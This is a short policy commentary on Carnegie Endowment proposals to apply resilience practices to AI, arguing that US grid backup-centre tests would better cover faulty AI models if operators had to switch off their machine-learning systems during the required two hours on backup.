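In their December 2026 proposals for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations apply established resilience practices to AI. None of these bodies has to adopt the proposals. The history of grid standards suggests this can work, because the United States made them mandatory after the 2003 blackout.

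Those standards come closest to providing the proof that is missing elsewhere. Large grid operators must have a plan for losing their main control centre and test it every year, including at least two continuous hours on the backup. But the backup centre may run the same AI as the main one, in which case the test shows that the company can cope with a fire but gives little evidence that it can cope with a faulty model. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring operators to switch off their machine-learning systems for those two hours.
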